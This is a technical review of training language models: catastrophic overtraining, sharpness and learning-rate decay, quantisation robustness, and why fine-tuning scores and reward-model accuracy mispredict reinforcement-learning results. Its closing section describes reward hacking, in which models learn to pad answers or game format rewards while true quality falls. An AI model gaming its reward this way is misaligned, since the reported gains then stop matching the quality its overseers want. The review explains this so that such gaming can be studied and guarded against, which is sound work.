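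Later methods build on the same idea of staying close to the original model. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes several, including FLYP, which fine-tunes with a loss like the one used in pre-training, and Model Stock, which chooses the mixture separately for each layer. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that an equal mixture (α = 0.5) was no longer close to optimal with its own fine-tuning method, perhaps because that method moves the weights out of the region they share with the original model.

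*Losing the name before the box* (2026) averaged the weights of original and fine-tuned object detectors, because fine-tuning had made the detectors worse at recognising objects outside the fine-tuning categories. Averaging recovered 6.28 points in one comparison and 2.74 in another. The original model's share of the best mixture was about 25% when the permitted loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning categories was one point, and about 36% when it was five points. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports that averaging was unnecessary for a speech recogniser trained on little data.

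### When longer pre-training gives a worse final model

Language-model developers often keep pre-training for as long as the base model improves. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fine-tuned model improves too. They used published versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pre-training. They fine-tuned each version on sample requests and good answers, which is called instruction tuning.

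A language model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) scored higher before fine-tuning than a version of the same model pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After instruction tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance then matched that of a version pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the base model was still improving on every test they used as pre-training continued.

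The effect varied with the task and the size of the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its image score kept improving with longer pre-training, although some of its text scores fell. Models with 7 billion weights showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-weight model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it.

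The OLMo-1B comparison also has a flaw, which Springer and colleagues acknowledge. All its versions come from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later versions were trained on more tokens and at a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, they trained their own models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

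The researchers first tested a simple change to the pre-trained models, adding random Gaussian noise to their weights. With more pre-training, the base model predicted web text better, but the same amount of noise did more damage. They call this growing fragility progressive sensitivity. At first the base model improved faster than the damage grew, but later the damage grew faster, so the noisy model's error fell and then rose. The stronger the noise, the earlier in pre-training the error began to rise.

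Their theory for linear networks shows how such a curve can arise. The network learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ², but it also gives the noise another feature to disturb, which adds c × σ. Here c grows with the amount of noise. A feature weaker than c therefore does more harm than good. With five features of strengths 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and c = 2.5, the errors are as follows, leaving out a constant that is the same at every stage:

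| Features learned | Error without noise | Error added by noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| 1 | 30 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 22.5 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| 5 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The model that has learned three features performs best after its weights are disturbed, even though the base model keeps improving until it has learned all five. With c = 0.5, the model that has learned all five performs best after the disturbance, which illustrates why overtraining may not appear when the weights change only slightly.

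Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced similar curves. In practice, developers would adjust the learning rate. A lower rate does less damage but can also prevent the model from learning the new task. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on six tasks, using the best learning rate for each. With enough pre-training, the model still became worse at predicting general text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, and worse at the new task itself on two.

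### How learning-rate decay makes a model sharper

Springer and colleagues didn't establish why the weights become more sensitive. Research from 2026 points to learning-rate decay, the common practice of shrinking weight updates towards the end of pre-training because this lowers the loss.

The explanation relies on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. For a single weight w with loss ½sw², the sharpness is s. The gradient is sw, so one update with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. Each update moves the weight closer to the minimum at zero if s is less than 2/η, but overshoots to a point further away if s is greater. Training with a learning rate of 0.01 therefore can't settle in a minimum with a sharpness above 200, but training with a learning rate of 0.001 can settle in any with a sharpness below 2,000.

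In many neural networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near there. Lowering η raises this limit, so sharpness can rise again. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, caution that nobody has proved that large language models follow this rule, partly because their training methods adjust the step size for each weight.

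Sharpness matters for fine-tuning because a small move away from a minimum raises the loss by about

½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in the direction of the move

Fine-tuning can damage a model's earlier abilities, which researchers call forgetting. If one base model is three times as sharp as another in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights, moving them the same distance causes three times as much forgetting.

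Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of five language models at different points in pre-training by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of them, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Apertus with 8 billion, were trained with a constant learning rate for most of pre-training and a short decay at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and then rose steeply. When they fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM3 for 500 steps, forgetting jumped at the point where the decay had begun.

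The important part of this result is that the jump comes at the start of the decay. This timing is a new finding, and it links progressive sensitivity to a setting that developers control. It is unsurprising that sharpness and progressive sensitivity go together, because measuring sharpness by adding noise is very close to how Springer and colleagues measured the sensitivity.

Rofin and colleagues nevertheless say they can't claim causality, and their only direct test failed. They resumed pre-training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their different training data affected the result.

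The learning rate during fine-tuning has the opposite effect. In four models with about a billion weights each, Rofin and colleagues found that a higher fine-tuning rate caused more forgetting even at the same fine-tuning loss. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in the model's internal features but less than doubled the reduction in loss. Larger steps therefore change the features more for the same reduction in loss. They recommend the smallest fine-tuning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task, although they mostly compared models by training loss, which is not a measure of that performance.

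### Pre-training without the decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide stronger evidence about cause and effect, because they trained models on the same data with different learning-rate schedules. One schedule kept the learning rate constant to the end and the others lowered it to 10% of its maximum or to zero. They tuned the fine-tuning rate separately for each model. Some runs also included mid-training, an extra stage on higher-quality data before fine-tuning. The table compares the constant schedule with the best decaying one on each measure, in points:

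| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens and mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains are small, and a gain of 0.3 points could be chance, but the order reverses in all six comparisons. The decaying schedules also produced models two to three times as sharp. Across the seven schedules in the smallest experiment, sharper models did worse after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71. This fits the explanation, though seven models are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

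A developer who chose the schedule by the base model's score would have picked the wrong model each time. Kang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Skipping the decay does, however, make the base model worse for anyone who uses it without fine-tuning.

### Training directly for low sharpness

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the decay but trained the model to tolerate changes to its weights. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), closely resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights instead of the input:

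minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), where the maximum is over all weight changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

Watts and colleagues pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on five datasets. SAM reduced forgetting most in a 60-million-weight model fine-tuned on computer code. When both versions had learned the new task equally well, loss on general text had risen by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with ordinary pre-training, so the rise was 80% smaller with SAM. This benefit might have arisen because SAM trained more slowly, which would have had an effect like stopping early. To check this, they compared base models with equal pre-training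 loss, and those trained with SAM still showed less forgetting.

Two changes to ordinary training also reduced forgetting and took less compute. One was raising the maximum learning rate, which helped even when it made the base model worse. The other was shortening the learning-rate decay. The base model was best when the decay took up 20% of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5%, the shortest decay in the experiment.

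Using SAM only during a decay that lasts 10% of training adds about 10% to the computation and keeps much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues tried a similar approach on OLMo-2-1B, a newer model already pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, by using SAM for a further 50 billion. Its average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the same training without SAM. After fine-tuning, the SAM version lost less of its general ability on three of four datasets:

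| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 31% |
| Mathematics questions and answers (StackMathQA) | 22% |
| Instructions (Tülu-3) | 35% |
| Music (MusicPile) | no improvement |

They also checked the explanation in their 60-million-parameter models. SAM reduced the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, and its benefit did not come from moving the weights a shorter distance. The curvature formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after large changes to the weights, so it is better for identifying which of two models is more fragile than for predicting how much performance either will lose.

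### Why some models lose more from quantisation

Quantisation also changes the weights, by rounding them. If sharpness explains forgetting, it should also affect how much rounding degrades a model. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured this degradation in hundreds of intermediate versions of open language models with up to 32 billion weights. They define the quantisation error as the relative increase in loss, so a rise from 2.00 to 2.06 is an error of 3%.

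In SmolLM3, quantisation error rose early in pre-training, stayed roughly level over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and then rose sharply when the learning rate began to decay. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew faster when the decay was steeper. Later training stages can raise or lower the error. For SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit quantisation, the next stage, training on reasoning, greatly increased it, and instruction tuning reduced it again.

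Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained smaller models, changing one setting at a time. Higher learning rates led to lower quantisation error, in some cases with almost the same loss before quantisation. Rounding moved the weights further at higher learning rates, but the loss around them was so much flatter that it rose less. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also reduced the error, but by less than a higher learning rate did.

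Watts and colleagues found the same pattern in 60-million-parameter models, which tolerated 4-bit quantisation best when trained at the highest learning rate tested, ten times the best rate for the base model. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also helped. After 24 billion tokens of training, quantisation raised the loss by 0.08 with SAM and by 0.14 without it. When quantised to 4 bits, the SAM version of OLMo-2-1B lost 40% less of its benchmark score than the ordinary version.

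A model that loses more from quantisation can still be the better choice. If quantisation raises model A's loss from 3.00 to 3.06 and model B's from 2.90 to 2.98, B's loss rises more but is still lower. Quantisation can also reverse the ranking of models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and averaged its recent versions instead of decaying the rate. The averaged model was worse than models trained with decay at full precision, but better than all of them at 3 bits. Averaging also helped in released models. The final SmolLM3, a mixture of 90% of one version and 10% of an earlier one, was less sensitive to quantisation than either.

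### Whether the token count or the schedule is to blame

Two 2024 papers, one by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues and one by Ouyang and colleagues, concluded that training on more data makes models harder to quantise. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the learning-rate schedule mostly explains those results. They also found that quantisation error rose during training if they lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. In another test, 160-million-parameter models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had similar errors once the learning rate had been lowered.

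Yano and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule while keeping the number of tokens the same, so the schedule clearly has an effect of its own. SmolLM3 did not become much more fragile when trained on trillions of additional tokens at a constant rate. The decline in OLMo-1B is therefore weak evidence against long pre-training itself.

But the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation either. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in every controlled run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive, possibly because longer runs also spend more time at low rates. Under their gradual schedule, the rate is below a tenth of its maximum for about the last fifth of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest. These experiments therefore don't fully separate the effect of more data from that of more time at a low learning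 rate.

Watts and colleagues found that training 60-million-parameter models on more tokens made them more fragile under 4-bit quantisation, even when learning-rate decay took up only the last 10% of training. This seems to conflict with Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results for 160-million-parameter models, but the smaller models were trained on up to 3,200 tokens per parameter and the larger ones on only up to about 600. The most likely explanation is that decay causes most of the fragility and has a greater effect in small models trained on a lot of data. Testing this would require varying the number of tokens and the length of the decay independently in a large model. Released models are of limited help because their developers often change the training data when the decay begins. For example, OLMo 2 switched to higher-quality data during its steep decay.

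Developers can choose the right base model without settling this question. They can fine-tune and quantise a few candidates, which takes little compute compared with pre-training, and see which performs best afterwards. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues recommend testing quantisation while choosing the training settings, because the learning-rate schedule is hard to change once the large run has started.

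## Why fine-tuning scores and reward-model accuracy mispredict reinforcement learning

Developers preparing a language model for reinforcement learning usually choose the fine-tuned model with the best benchmark result and, if they need a reward model, the one that agrees most often with human judgements. Either choice can lead to poor results, because a high score at one stage does not guarantee good performance after the next stage's optimisation. This stage mismatch can also occur when a base model that has been pre-trained for too long is fine-tuned.

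### When a higher fine-tuning score leads to a worse final model

Kang and colleagues trained models with up to 12 billion weights and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, they used a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

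In one set of experiments with Llama-3-8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Repeating examples during fine-tuning could raise the first score and lower the second. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B scored 5 points lower after fine-tuning on varied examples than on repeated ones, but 5.9 points higher after reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo, the 12-billion-weight model, scored higher with eight passes through its examples than with two after fine-tuning, but lower after reinforcement learning. In most experiments, however, two passes through half the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

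Scores from fine-tuning on short examples were also misleading. The shortest worked solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises fast. But models fine-tuned on them gained much less from reinforcement learning than models fine-tuned on a random selection. With Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning greatly improved the score before reinforcement learning, yet after it several fine-tuned versions scored the same as or worse than the version without fine-tuning.

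Changing the training loss can have the same effect. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with many different losses, then applied identical reinforcement learning to each. A loss that ignored tokens in the example solutions to which the model assigned low probability gave Qwen3-1.7B the best score before reinforcement learning and the worst afterwards. *PriFT* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a fine-tuning method called DFT produced a stronger model that then gained less from reinforcement learning. In both the puzzle result and the short examples, fine-tuning concentrated on what the model could already nearly do.

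Zhang and colleagues blame the difference between the example solutions and the answers the model writes itself during reinforcement learning. The examples typically come from another model. Suppose they usually go from step A to steps B and C, but the model would almost never continue that way. Training on them makes A more likely, and during reinforcement learning the model reaches A and then continues in a way the examples never covered. Their remedy gives a token less weight if the model is unlikely to continue from it as the example does. With this change, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.3% on the puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% without it.

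### Why success over many attempts is a better guide

The usual fine-tuning score is pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Take two fine-tuned models and a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| | Model A | Model B |
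|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, easy question | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a right answer, hard question | 0.1% | 10% |
| Pass@1 over the whole test | 45% | 35% |
| Pass@64 over the whole test | 53% | 99.9% |
| Chance that 16 answers to a hard question include a right one | 1.6% | 81.5% |

Model A has the better fine-tuning score, but it would learn from hard questions much less often than model B. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a question when all 16 answers are wrong. On a hard question, model A would learn something from about one group in 63, and model B from about four in five. Model A could still improve on hard questions if what it learns from easy ones carries over, but it starts at a large disadvantage.

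Researchers estimate pass@k from a larger number of answers, n, of which c are right:

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (number of ways to choose k of all n answers)

If only one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is ½. Kang and colleagues computed pass@64 from 256 answers per question.

They also tried predicting the final score from the loss on held-out examples, which are worked solutions from the same source that the model had not trained on. As a model makes more passes through its data, its benchmark score can keep rising even after this loss starts to rise, a sign that the model is memorising particular solutions. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final score, where 1 means both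 rank the models in the same order.

| Difference between the fine-tuned models | Language model | Fine-tuning score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

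Held-out loss has no entry in the last two rows because models trained on different datasets have no common set of held-out examples. The fine-tuning score has some predictive value here, but it is a mediocre guide. Each row is based on only 10 to 17 models, all trained on mathematics with GRPO.

When Zhang and colleagues compared different training losses, ranking the models by pass@k did not always match their final ranking either. Reinforcement learning also seems to lower pass@k. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), pass@1 on school mathematics problems kept rising when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, but pass@32 fell. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to find on the first attempt solutions that it previously needed many attempts to find. Researchers still disagree about whether it can also teach the model to find solutions it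 could not find before.

### TailSFT

If reinforcement learning depends on pass@k, fine-tuning could aim for pass@k directly. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, proposed a simple way to do this in August 2026. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every example solution, even one that the model can already produce. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so this takes probability away from other answers, some of which reinforcement learning could have used. TailSFT stops training on examples once the model has made enough progress on them:

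1. Before fine-tuning, record the model's loss on every example.
2. At each training step, compute the current loss on every example in the batch.
3. Drop a set fraction of the batch, namely the examples whose loss has fallen most since the start.
4. Update the weights on the remaining examples.

Suppose the loss on one example has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 and the loss on another from 3.0 to 1.0. A filter based only on current loss would drop the first example, but TailSFT drops the second because the model has improved on it far more. Malladi and colleagues argue that the starting model contains useful information about which correct answers are more natural than others, and that pushing them all to the same probability would destroy that information. They prove that, in a simplified setting, their filter with the right threshold preserves at least as much of the range of correct answers as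 ordinary fine-tuning or a filter based on current loss.

In an artificial route-finding task, ordinary fine-tuning gave the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but the filtered models had a much higher pass@8. A low loss could therefore mislead somebody choosing between two training methods, although loss helped Kang and colleagues decide how many passes over the data to make with a single method.

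Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. Pass@16 improved in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, by as much as 16.8 points, while pass@1 went up in some and down in others. They continued with GRPO in five cases:

| Fine-tuning data | Test | Pass@1 before RL, ordinary / TailSFT | Pass@1 after RL, ordinary / TailSFT |
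|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8% / 25.2% | 57.7% / 60.3% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7% / 4.0% | 14.4% / 15.6% |
| BigCode | MBPP+ (programming) | 53.0% / 51.4% | 69.6% / 73.5% |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | 55.4% / 54.6% | 70.5% / 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 58.3% / 55.8% | 74.7% / 76.3% |

The final gains range from 1.2 to 3.9 points. In all three programming cases, the TailSFT model was worse before reinforcement learning and better after it, so a team that compared the methods by pass@1 would have rejected TailSFT each time. The team could still have used pass@1 to choose the right dataset, because with ordinary fine-tuning, BigCode is the worst of the three and OpenCodeInstruct the best both before and after reinforcement learning.

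TailSFT doesn't always help, and on one programming benchmark it lowered pass@16 by 2.7 points. A proposed check for whether it will help needs only the starting model and one ordinary fine-tuning run. On problems that the starting model can sometimes solve, the check compares ordinary fine-tuning's total losses in estimated pass@16 with its total gains. In all 11 cases where the losses were larger, TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems or left it practically unchanged.

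### How much the example solutions matter

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, went further and fine-tuned on wrong solutions. They took school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection and made 360 damaged versions of the data, using errors of the kind models make, such as multiplying instead of dividing. In a third of these versions, they carried the error through to a wrong final answer. In another third they put the correct final answer after faulty steps, and in the rest they put a wrong final answer after correct steps. They trained OLMo-2-1B on each damaged version and on one correct version, and measured performance with pass@2.

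The model scored 43.6% after fine-tuning on correct solutions, while versions fine-tuned on solutions that all contained errors averaged 13.8%. But after GRPO, which used the correct answers, all versions scored about 60%, and the correlation between scores before and after GRPO was close to zero. This low correlation is less serious than it sounds, because no version trained on errors finished more than 1.8 points below the one trained on correct solutions, which left hardly any difference to predict.

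Fine-tuning on wrong answers can prepare a model for reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning on full, correct solutions. Misra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples of sums with wrong results, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO, this version reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the one trained on correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% for a model without any fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out an answer, and that it learned to reason during reinforcement learning. This may not hold for harder tasks. A small model can reach the right answer to a school problem by chance fairly often, but where right answers are rare, reinforcement learning could be unable to start without good example solutions.

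Fine-tuning can also turn out to be wasted effort. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, compared reinforcement learning alone with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 27.9% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
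| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7% | 18.3% | 21.8% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 37.6% | 42.9% | 45.5% |

"Untrained" here means without this extra training. Fine-tuning almost doubled the score of Qwen2.5-3B, but the advantage disappeared during reinforcement learning, and the two-step procedure took 12.3 hours instead of 6.1. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score after fine-tuning was already below the original model's, which was a correct warning.

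### Accuracy and variance of a reward model

When no program can check the answers, developers use a reward model trained on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They usually judge it by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. This measure depends only on the order of the scores. Reward variance depends on how far apart they are:

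reward variance = the average of (score − average score)², over the answers that the language model tends to give to a prompt

Suppose a language model gives a poor, a fair and a good answer equally often, and two reward models score them on a scale from −1 to 1:

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fair answer | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Good answer | 0.52 | 1.00 |
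| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.187 |

Reward model 1 ranks every pair correctly, but perhaps most of its scale separates sensible answers from gibberish, which the language model never produces. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards an answer equals its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the good answer, the initial push is ⅓ × 0.01 with reward model 1 and ⅓ × 0.6 with reward model 2. Reward model 2 is less accurate, but its push is 60 times as strong, so the language model learns to favour the good answer much faster.

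Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. The time that reinforcement learning needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold lower variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. In the example, the variance of reward model 1 is 2,800 times lower, which raises the minimum about 14-fold. The bound applies to any reward being measured, including the true one. It holds because low variance keeps the slope of the objective close to zero for a long time. It is only a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

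A second theorem covers a simpler kind of language model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. Training it with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast, provided that the reward model scores one excellent answer much higher than all the others. Razin and colleagues also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the language model, which a single leaderboard can't reflect. The same reward model may give widely spaced scores to one language model's answers and almost equal scores to another's.

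How much accuracy matters also depends on how the reward model is used. If the language model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, only the ranking of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Experiments with more and less accurate reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true reward, so they used the scores of a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its judgements of answers from a public dataset and from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they wanted to improve, and varied the mix for each. They built a sixth reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order.

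| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the trained reward models raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, excluding the true reward, the increase in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on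 the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't mean that accuracy is normally harmful.

The last column of the table shows a more ordinary problem, a distribution shift between how reward models are tested and how they are used. Benchmarks normally test them on answers collected in advance, like those in the dataset, while reinforcement learning uses answers the language model writes during training. Among the five trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on the dataset had the lowest accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and reinforcement learning with it worked poorly.

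An earlier experiment by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, suggested that moderately accurate reward models work best. They saved reward models at many points in training, with accuracies from 44% to 77%, and used them to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions. The language models that scored highest for relevance, for factuality and for completeness were each trained with a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

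This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Reward models with accuracies between 70% and 78% judged the final answers, so some of the differences may be judging errors. There were also many more moderately accurate candidate reward models than highly accurate ones, and when results are noisy, the single best one is more likely to come from the larger group. Reward variance only partly explains the result. The best-performing reward model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

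Larger models show the same mismatch. *R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately with two reward models that had similar results on three standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance on independent tests kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it.

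### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sorted reward errors by their effect on training. They used the rule above, in which the push towards an answer equals its probability times how far its score exceeds the average.

Many reward-model errors are therefore harmless. A wrong score makes little difference if the language model almost never gives the answer being scored. It also does little harm if it is below the current average, unless the answer is the best one, because the model then becomes less likely to give that answer anyway.

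Other errors are beneficial. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all other answers −1, and that the language model gives them 1%, 19% and 80% of the time. The average score is −0.638. The initial push is 0.01 × 1.638 = 0.016 towards the best answer and 0.19 × 1.438 = 0.273 towards the mediocre one, or about 17 times as much. As the mediocre answer becomes more common, the average approaches 0.8 and the best answer's advantage over it shrinks to 0.2, so progress almost stops. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer scores above average, and the model moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

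A reward-model error is harmful if it gives a bad answer a higher score than the best answer. An error that gives a bad answer only a middling score can also be harmful, because if that answer is common, it can delay training just as the mediocre answer did.

The same reasoning applies to partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to write replies that met two formal requirements, such as starting with a verb. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only replies that met both could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard at the start, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including one where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

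A better measure of reward models should therefore ignore the harmless errors. Shang and colleagues define a harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalise a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the language model's current average. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted the language model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually gave results closer to those of the best choice. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory has not yet produced a good predictor.

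### Reward hacking and the case for accuracy

An inaccurate reward model is still unsafe to use because it can lead to reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without a matching rise in the quality that the reward should represent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers that reward models score highly and people dislike. A reward model can do well on held-out pairs and still overrate such answers, because the pairs may contain few of them. Reinforcement learning then searches for these answers, much as an adversarial attack searches for inputs that a model gets wrong.

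This danger already appears in the results of Razin and colleagues. Their less accurate reward models did better in the first few passes through the data, but in longer runs the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In the tests with public reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. A reward model's variance affects how fast the language model changes, but whether those changes are useful depends partly on the reward model's accuracy.

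Rewards that a program computes are open to hacking too if they check the wrong thing:

- In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to pad its answers. The measured reward ended at 0.940, while the true one fell from 0.731 to 0.667, although on only 96 test episodes.
- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for the format of answers about charts became 4.7 times as high, while accuracy became only 1.1 times as high.
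- *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run in which the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

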